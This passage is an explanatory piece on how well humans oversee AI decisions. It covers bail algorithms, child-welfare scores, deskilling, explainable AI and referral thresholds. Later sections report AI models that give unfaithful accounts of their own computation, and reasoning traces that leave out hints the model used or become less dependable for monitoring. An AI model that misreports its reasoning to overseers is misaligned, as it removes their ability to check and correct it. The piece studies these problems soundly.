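### What happens when people and machines decide together

Reviewers in experiments often fall short of this standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

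The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, the typical spread of the scores, using Hedges' *g*. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped the people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured performance would have done better, on average, to use only the stronger of the two.

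The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
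|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, the AI got 27 in 100 wrong and the combination got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27. On the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This guess fits the algebra, since a weaker reviewer has to be selective about overruling the AI and is probably bad at it.

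Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments used very different tasks and participants, including doctors, students and paid online workers, and their results vary a great deal. They also predate the newest systems. If the pattern holds, improvements in AI since then will have made useful review harder, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

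In-Mind uses a German verb for this, *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. It gives three reasons why people do it: they feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute, they underestimate the system's accuracy even after seeing the figures, and they trust human advice more than the same advice from a machine. These reasons have the opposite effect to automation bias, so one reviewer may accept too much and another too little, and we can't tell from either mistake which cases the system got wrong.

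Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied what people do when they may adjust a recommendation, and summarise their experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical advice, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

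When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change it by less. A reviewer meant to guard against serious errors should do the opposite. However, the students weren't experts and had only a short profile, so they had little chance of knowing anything the model had missed.

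*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025), by contrast, reports preliminary findings that oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. Its controlled economic experiment compared human managers, an algorithm, and an algorithm with a human overseer. Greater trust matters to an employer even if the effect on accuracy turns out to be small, but preliminary findings from one experiment don't carry much weight against the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis.

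### Judges who overrule a risk score

The best evidence from real decisions comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

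The researchers could not count correct overrides directly, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Some judges may also override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more or fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or get arrested, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 14 such cases, or 17.5 per cent, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

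The researchers estimated that second figure by comparing judges. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all judges faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate how all the defendants below that score would have behaved if released.

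On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a rise of about 15 per cent over the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm, though their overrides were similar to the other judges' in number and in the kind of defendant involved.

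The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges put greater weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put greater weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to cases in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. After hearing such a case, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

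The algorithm in this study is a simple points score that anyone can add up, so the judges failed even without the extra problem of opacity. But they generally decided from a written report before seeing the defendant, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes, conditions that would make anyone's review worse. New arrests are also only a proxy for new crimes, although the results were similar when the researchers looked only at missed court dates.

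The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who the best 10 per cent are, even with hundreds of cases each. This makes it hard to let only those judges overrule the algorithm and have the rest follow it. It would be harder still in most organisations, which have far fewer cases per reviewer.

Public pressure doesn't seem to solve the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

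Judges also respond to a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that this happened even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably a judge who follows the recommendation expects less blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, a reviewer's agreement with a system is poor evidence that she has checked its decision.

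### Child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a more encouraging case. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. A tool uses hundreds of items in public records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

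Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs into the tool. Some database queries returned zero instead of the correct count, so a family with a long record might look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

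The workers had two advantages over the ETH students. They had spoken to the caller, who might have mentioned something that wasn't in any database, and they could look up many of the family's records themselves. A worker who sees a low score for a family with a long file has good reason to doubt the score.

The result has two limits. Most of the scores on screen were equal or very close to the correct ones, so large errors were uncommon. Also, a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs. The result therefore shows that the workers could notice bad data, but not that they could notice when the tool misjudged a family while working as its designers intended.

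Workers elsewhere are also willing to disagree with a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but they seldom changed a decision to match a score. They said that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past and didn't account for its present circumstances. Reviewers need to judge independently of the system to be useful, but their independence doesn't make their overrides correct. The caseworkers may well have been right, but the less skilled bail judges could have said the same, and the transcripts can't show which group of judges the caseworkers resemble.

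### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

All these studies treat the reviewer's ability as fixed. Bainbridge expected it to decline, and a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that it can. AI systems can highlight possible growths during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

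Researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate was 28.4 per cent before the doctors began using AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

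The Hospitalist reports that the study compared 795 examinations from before the centres introduced AI with 648 from after, and that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients in the earlier period and 8 in the later one, far too few to show whether they missed more cancers. The study was also observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the type of patient examined without AI. The decline is a serious warning, but showing that AI caused it would take a randomised trial.

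If the effect is real, it weakens case review in two ways. The hospital becomes less able to carry on when the system fails, and the doctor gradually gets worse at judging the system's output. The same could happen to the exam board if its examiners stopped marking essays themselves and only approved the model's marks. Within a few years, they might have no firm sense of what deserves a 4 apart from what the model gives a 4.

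*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a similar argument about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction. Agents often ask the user for permission to continue, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests. The paper also warns that careless approvals may reinforce poor work in the next version, because developers train many systems on people's reactions.

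The practical remedy is to keep reviewers practising. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impossible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers and preserving time for skilled work. This uses some of the labour that the system was meant to save, and during those periods people make decisions that the system might have made better. An exam board can avoid the second problem by having examiners mark some scripts without seeing the model's mark, and using the examiners' marks only for practice and comparison.

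### Should a system be clearly better than people before anyone uses it?

Some researchers conclude that because people can't be relied on to watch a mostly reliable machine, nobody should use one for high-stakes decisions unless it is clearly better than a skilled person. A system that good doesn't need an attentive monitor. The researchers allow exceptions, such as a weaker tool that draws on information the human decision-maker doesn't have.

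The rule sounds sensible, but complacency alone doesn't justify the word "clearly". Suppose people get 90 per cent of decisions right and the system gets 92 per cent. If a bored reviewer accepts everything, accuracy is 92 per cent, still better than before. A reviewer who interferes is a larger danger. Suppose she catches 20 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct decisions. Out of 1,000 cases, she corrects 16 errors and introduces 46, so accuracy drops to 89 per cent and the organisation would have been better off without the system. If the system were right 97 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would reduce accuracy to 92.75 per cent, still better than people alone. A wide margin therefore allows for bad review, errors in the accuracy figures and some loss of human skill.

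The rule is too strict for tools that only advise. The AI that classified birds was worse than people, yet it raised their accuracy from 81 to 90 per cent, and Vaccaro and colleagues found similar gains across the experiments in which people outperformed the AI. Classifying birds is a low-stakes task, but a doctor might also benefit from a second opinion slightly worse than her own, provided it makes different mistakes and she keeps making up her own mind. Organisations should therefore demand a clear advantage from a system whose decisions take effect unless somebody objects, and test an advisory tool by whether people decide better with it. But an advisory tool can become a decision-maker without anyone planning it. As it improves, people check it less, and after a few years the doctor may be approving its diagnoses by habit. The organisation then needs to hold it to the stricter standard.

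### When review does help

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. The skilled bail judges seem to have used such information, and the hotline workers had what they heard on the phone call. A doctor who keeps an asthma patient with pneumonia in the hospital, whatever the model predicts, also relies on knowledge that the model lacks.

This suggests that a reviewer could do better by overriding the system only when she has a specific fact that it could not have used, instead of deciding each case again. On the hotline, for example, a caller might say that a violent partner has just moved back in. Suppose the reviewer reads 1,000 decisions, of which the system got 950 right. She might catch just 15 of the 50 errors this way and wrongly overturn 3 correct decisions, which would raise accuracy from 95 to 96.2 per cent. The reviewer in the bursary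 example caught twice as many errors but made the result worse. Asking reviewers to name the fact behind each override would encourage this restraint and leave a record that somebody can check.

New information isn't always useful, though. The less skilled judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and it misled them. An organisation needs some evidence that its reviewers rely on facts that predict the outcome.

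It also helps if reviewers form an opinion before they see the system's answer, because people agree with a machine more readily when its answer comes first. This takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole job herself. The extra time may be justified for a bail decision, but reviewing 200,000 essays this way would remove most of the benefit of having a model. In that case, reviewers' time may be better spent deciding some cases themselves and leaving the rest to the system.

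Finally, an organisation can measure its reviewers directly by mixing in cases whose right answers it already knows. If a reviewer overturns 24 of 40 decisions known to be wrong, her *c* is about 60 per cent. Measuring *f* takes many more cases because the figures that matter are so small. If the system is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who overturns 4 in 1,000 correct decisions may be useful, while one who overturns 8 may be harmful. Planted errors may also keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests, and later showing them their results, might prevent that loss of trust.

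## Do explanations of the system help people to control it?

Reviewers do best when they have information that the system lacks. Knowing why the system reached its result might also help them, since a bad reason could reveal an error. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply such reasons, but "explanation" can mean very different things. A bank, for example, can keep an opaque model and add an explanation of each decision, or replace the model with one that is simple enough to read. It can also rely on research into the inner workings of the trained network, but this research is still at an early stage.

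### One loan application

Suppose an opaque model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to those who score 60 or above. A typical applicant owes £5,000, has missed no payments and scores 70. One woman who owes £9,000 and has missed two payments, but is otherwise typical, scores 48.

Feature attribution divides the 22-point gap among the facts about her. To do this, the software runs the model on invented applicants who share only some of those facts.

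| Debt | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | None | 70 |
| £9,000 | None | 64 |
| £5,000 | Two | 62 |
| £9,000 | Two | 48 |

If we change the debt first, she loses 6 points for the debt and another 16 for the missed payments. If we change the missed payments first, she loses 8 points for them and 14 for the debt. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over the possible orders, so it assigns −10 to the debt and −12 to the missed payments. Twelve facts can be changed in about 479 million orders, so the software has to approximate the average.

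A counterfactual is the smallest change that would alter the result. If the woman owed £5,500, her score would reach 60 and she would get the loan. She would also get it if she had missed no payments, since her score would be 64. The attribution doesn't show that either change would be enough. But somebody has to decide whether owing £3,500 less is a smaller change than missing two fewer payments, and the bank might prefer to mention the debt because she can still reduce it.

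Both methods also work on essays. An attribution highlights the words or sentences that raised or lowered the mark, and a counterfactual is an edited essay that gets a different mark.

These methods describe an opaque model from the outside. A short points table, by contrast, is the whole model:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Same job for two years | 3 |
| No missed payments in the past year | 4 |
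| Debt below a quarter of yearly income | 3 |

Suppose the bank requires 6 points for a loan. If the woman has a steady job but fails the other two tests, she gets 3 points, so the bank turns her down. She can see that paying off some debt would bring her to 6. The table might still be a bad way to choose borrowers, but the explanation must match the calculation because the table is both.

### Whether reviewers reject more wrong answers

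A good explanation should lead a reviewer to accept more of the system's right answers and reject more of its wrong ones. An explanation that merely makes the system more convincing will lead her to accept more of both. If the system is usually right, her overall accuracy will rise even though she has become worse at catching errors. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

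*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an early large experiment with 1,626 people. In several earlier studies that the paper reviews, explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better still. The experiment therefore used examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. The participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

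On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, or 88 when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception. People did somewhat better with an explanation when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

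The newest systems write much more fluent explanations, but the pattern looks similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice, on cars chosen so that it was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

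Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, because most of the advice was right. But when the advice is 75 per cent accurate, a reviewer improves on it only if she catches errors at more than three times the rate at which she overturns correct answers. On these figures, the ratio was about 1.3 without explanations and 1.5 with them. The best group got 66.9 per cent of the cars right, so its members would have done better by accepting all the advice.

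The experiment also tested a more detailed display, which showed separate verdicts from the car's photographs and from its specifications. With this display, people followed right advice more often but overrode wrong advice less often, 35.8 per cent of the time instead of 41.9 per cent. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that agreement was no sign of a correct answer. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources may well be such a sign, so people's reaction was more reasonable than it looks. However, they made no detectable use of disagreement between the verdicts.

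In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Written explanations from GPT-4o made people rely on the AI more but made no significant difference to their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the added reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. Neutral explanations had this effect more clearly than ones written to be extremely persuasive, so making explanations less persuasive wouldn't solve the problem.

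Wrong advice can mislead doctors too, even when it comes with an explanation. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes a psychiatric study in which clinicians chose treatments with or without a machine recommendation and a brief justification. When the recommendation was wrong, those who saw it did worse than those without advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Experience may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites skin-diagnosis experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did when both saw written explanations.

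Results vary between studies. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several in which explanations improved accuracy or helped people judge when to rely on the AI. The broadest summary is a meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It found that explanations added only a little to the benefit of AI advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so a bank probably can't fix the problem by switching from attributions to counterfactuals.

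The best type of explanation may also depend on the person. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared attributions with more general summaries of the model, such as rules, for loan and job applications. When the AI was wrong and unsure, attributions made people who dislike effortful thinking less likely to copy it, and people who enjoy such thinking more likely to. This finding rests on only 133 decisions and may not replicate.

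### Explanations that a person can check

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counterexample. Participants answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that answered 6 in 10 correctly. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its errors, while people who also saw its written explanation corrected 47.5 per cent. The second group also followed more of its correct answers and reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, better than the AI alone.

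The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing piece of a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. The explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a theory that fits this difference. It argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify, whatever the explanation. A reader can follow a logical argument line by line and notice a gap. If an AI marker gives an essay a low mark because "the third paragraph has no evidence", a teacher can check the third paragraph. But a loan officer who reads "missed payments: −12" still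 can't tell whether the applicant would repay.

The theory doesn't explain every result. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their human-written explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Those explanations were at most two sentences long and may have been too short to check. When Cohen and colleagues reused them, people corrected 36.2 per cent of the AI's errors, fewer than with the AI's own explanations. Each group in Cohen and colleagues' experiment had only 20 people, so somebody should repeat it before an organisation relies on it.

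People can also believe they have verified an answer when they haven't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians used an assistant that answered questions about skin disease and cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

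When the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may be harder anyway, so the study doesn't prove that the citations led physicians to give up correct answers. It does show that asking doctors to check the sources is a weaker safeguard than one might expect.

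### Why a convincing explanation can be false

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its result. People can't judge this by how reasonable the explanation sounds.

Attributions depend on choices that the reader rarely sees. If the bank compared the woman with a typical refused applicant instead of a typical applicant, the points for debt and missed payments would change, even though the model and her score would stay the same. The software may also run the model on combinations of facts that hardly ever occur, for which the model's output means little. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same decision by the same model.

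A more basic problem with written explanations is that a language model learns to produce text that resembles good explanations, with no guarantee that the text matches the computation behind the answer. It is also easy to write a good argument for a wrong answer. For the LSAT questions, a member of Bansal's team wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced part of the computation inside their model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one. An overseer who believed this explanation would look for mistakes in carrying, which the model wasn't doing.

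### The case for readable models

The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that if an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. The points table avoids this problem because people can read the model itself.

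Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data are a table of meaningful facts. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A rule of a few lines, based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

The pneumonia research supports her, although it took two decades to produce a readable model that was as accurate as an opaque one. Using a readable model for tabular data can therefore sacrifice almost no accuracy, but only if somebody does the work to build a good one.

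Readable models are harder to build for images and text. In 2019, Rudin's group built a bird classifier that compares patches of a new picture with patches from its training pictures, such as one showing a particular type of wing. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks, but it is only partly readable, because a neural network still decides which patches look alike. A points table for grading essays would have to count features such as length and linking words, which leaves out most of what makes an essay good. No fully readable model comes close to large language models at understanding long texts.

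Where a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the difference can be serious. If the readable model mismarked one more essay in every 100, an exam board with 200,000 essays would give 2,000 more wrong marks. The board would have to weigh those marks against the errors it could find and fix because it could read the model.

A readable model also helps people review individual cases less than one might hope. The bail algorithm was a simple points score, and most judges still made worse decisions when they overrode it. In experiments on apartment prices, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Rudin's argument is strongest for the people who build and inspect a model, because they have time to study it and the power to change it.

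### Looking inside large models

To trace the addition, Anthropic's researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. It breaks the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers then followed how features influence one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it used features for Texas as an intermediate step to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test makes the explanation much more credible than a written one, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the model and then made the change.

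The method was still far from explaining an exam mark. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, while an essay has hundreds of words. Anthropic continued this research in July 2026 with a paper on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that words can express. Even a perfect list of those states would omit anything a model computes that can't readily be described in words.

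Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This may be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on the reasoning already written. An overseer might see from it that an AI agent plans to delete a file it was supposed to keep. But the written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

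This evidence may be getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less dependable for monitoring. Overseers should still read it because an alarming plan is a good reason to stop the system, though a harmless-looking plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Debugging and appeals

Explanations can be more useful to engineers than to reviewers. An engineer can collect attributions for 10,000 loan decisions and notice that an applicant's postcode affects the scores far more than expected. She can then retrain the model without the postcode and measure what happens. If the attributions misled her, the test will probably show it, and she will have wasted only an afternoon. A loan officer with three minutes per case can't run such a test. The engineers who discovered the asthma rule also had time to think about why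 it was there.

What engineers learn about a system can help reviewers choose which decisions to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Many began by checking every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they understood about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points. A short list of the question types that the system often grades wrongly might therefore help them more than an explanation of each mark.

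The person affected by a decision can also use an explanation, whether or not the law entitles her to one. Suppose the woman who was refused a loan sees that two missed payments lowered her score by 12 points, but she knows she never missed any. She can send the bank her statements, and once it corrects its records and runs the model again, she scores 64 and gets the loan. This works even if neither she nor the bank understands the model, as long as she knows which facts it used and has a way to correct them.

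A counterfactual could also help a rejected loan applicant by showing how much debt she needs to pay off, provided the bank hasn't changed the model by the time she reapplies. Exam boards have to be more careful, because if a pupil learns that two more instances of "however" would have raised her mark, next year's pupils will write "however" more often. The board should look for edits like this itself before the exam, while it can still fix the model.

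## Which decisions should be passed to a person?

An exam board with 200,000 essays can't afford careful human checks of every mark, and hurried checks can make the marks worse. It can do better by giving examiners only the essays on which they are likely to improve on the model. Referral means passing selected cases from the system to a person, by a rule fixed in advance. For essays, it could work like this:

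1. The model computes a probability for each possible mark from 1 to 6. It gives the essay the most probable mark, and that probability is its confidence.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold that the board chose beforehand, the mark stands. Otherwise the essay goes to an examiner.
3. The examiner marks the essay, and her mark is final.
4. A panel later re-marks a sample of essays, and the board uses the results to reset the threshold.

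Texas uses a version of this for the essays in its state tests.

### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the model's mark is right, *L* the cost of a wrong mark, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the examiner's error rate. If the board keeps the model's mark, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it refers the essay, it pays *r* for certain, and the examiner may still get the mark wrong, so the expected cost is *r* + *hL*. The board should therefore refer the essay when

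(1 − *p*)*L* > *r* + *hL*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *h* − *r*/*L*

Suppose a wrong mark does £100 worth of harm, a review costs £3 and examiners get 4 per cent of marks wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.93. An essay with a confidence of 0.90 has an expected cost of £10 if the board keeps the mark and £7 if it refers the essay, so an examiner should see it. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected cost of keeping the mark falls to £5, which is less than the £7 for a referral, so the board should keep it.

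Referring only the uncertain cases can save a lot of money. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.98 on 150,000 essays and 0.80 on the other 50,000. Keeping every mark costs £1.3 million in expected harm, and sending every essay to an examiner costs £1.4 million. Referring only the 50,000 uncertain essays costs £650,000.

Even when the model is unsure about an essay, review is worthwhile only if the examiner's error rate on that essay is lower than the model's by more than *r*/*L*, which is 3 percentage points here.

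### Hard essays and unfamiliar ones

The calculation used one examiner error rate for all essays, but essays that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. If examiners get 20 per cent of the 50,000 uncertain essays wrong, each referral costs £3 + £20 = £23, while keeping the model's mark costs £20. The board would pay £150,000 in fees without improving the marks. It therefore needs to measure *h* on the essays it refers, because an average over all essays will make referral look better than it is.

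A more dangerous problem is that the model can be confident and wrong. Suppose 2,000 of the essays with a confidence of 0.98 are answers written as letters, a form missing from the training data, and the model gets half of them wrong. The board expects about 40 errors among these essays and gets 1,000, none of which reach an examiner. Raising the threshold to 0.97 wouldn't help. Nor would any rule of this kind have caught the error of KataGo, a Go program that estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent shortly before it lost.

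Engineers can add a separate test of how closely a new essay resembles the training essays, and refer unusual ones to examiners however confident the system is. This catches letters if the test happens to measure what makes them unusual. The board also needs to check a random sample of the essays it did not refer, because the examiners' results cover only the referred ones.

### Testing the model's confidence

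The threshold only makes sense if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A confidence of 0.93 should mean that it is right 93 per cent of the time. To test this, the board can take 5,000 essays with marks that a panel has agreed on, group them by the model's confidence, and count how many the model got right in each group.

| Stated confidence | Essays | Average confidence | Model was right |
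|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 3,000 | 98% | 2,820 (94%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 92% | 880 (88%) |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 600 | 85% | 492 (82%) |
| Below 0.80 | 400 | 70% | 280 (70%) |

This invented model overstates its chance of being right by about 4 percentage points in the top two bands, so when it states 0.97, the actual chance is about 0.93. The board should either correct the stated figures or move the cut-off to 0.97.

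Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful referral. The model was right on 4,472 of the 5,000 essays, or about 89 per cent. If it gave every essay a confidence of 0.89, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the board couldn't tell which essays to refer. Its confidence also has to be lower on the essays it is more likely to get wrong, and this may work badly on new cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an independent test of a sepsis model already used in hospitals, which found an AUC of only 0.63, where 0.5 would be guessing.

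A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. In the earlier example of 100,000 pupils, the model mismarked 5 per cent of all scripts but half of the scripts from pupils with an unusual writing style. If its confidence were 0.95 on every script, the overall test would show perfect calibration, and none of the 4,000 errors in that group would go to a person. The board needs a separate table for each group it has reason to worry about.

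### Referral by stakes

Organisations often decide which cases to pass to a person by how much harm an error could do. *AI and Human Oversight* proposes a framework in which an organisation assesses a system's risk and then picks the form of oversight. In clinical trials, for example, a researcher should confirm the system's choice of participants, because a mistake could injure someone. For reports of non-serious side effects, the system can process most cases alone and flag those it can't handle, such as a report that might be serious after all.

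In the threshold formula, higher stakes mean a larger *L*. If a wrong mark costs £1,000 because a university place depends on it, the threshold rises from 0.93 to 0.957. If it costs only £10, the threshold falls to 0.66. But however large *L* is, the threshold never rises above 1 − *h*, or 0.96. High stakes justify spending more on review, but they don't make the examiner more accurate. If the model really is right 97 per cent of the time on an important essay, sending it to an examiner who is right 96 per cent of the time makes a serious error more likely.

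High stakes can justify a better review, though. Suppose a panel costs £20 and gets only 1 per cent of marks wrong. With £1,000 at stake, the threshold for using the panel is 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97, so it is worth convening for some essays that a single examiner shouldn't review. The formula leaves out the value of having a person who can give reasons for the result, so a board that cares about this may refer more essays than the threshold requires.

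### Referral on disagreement

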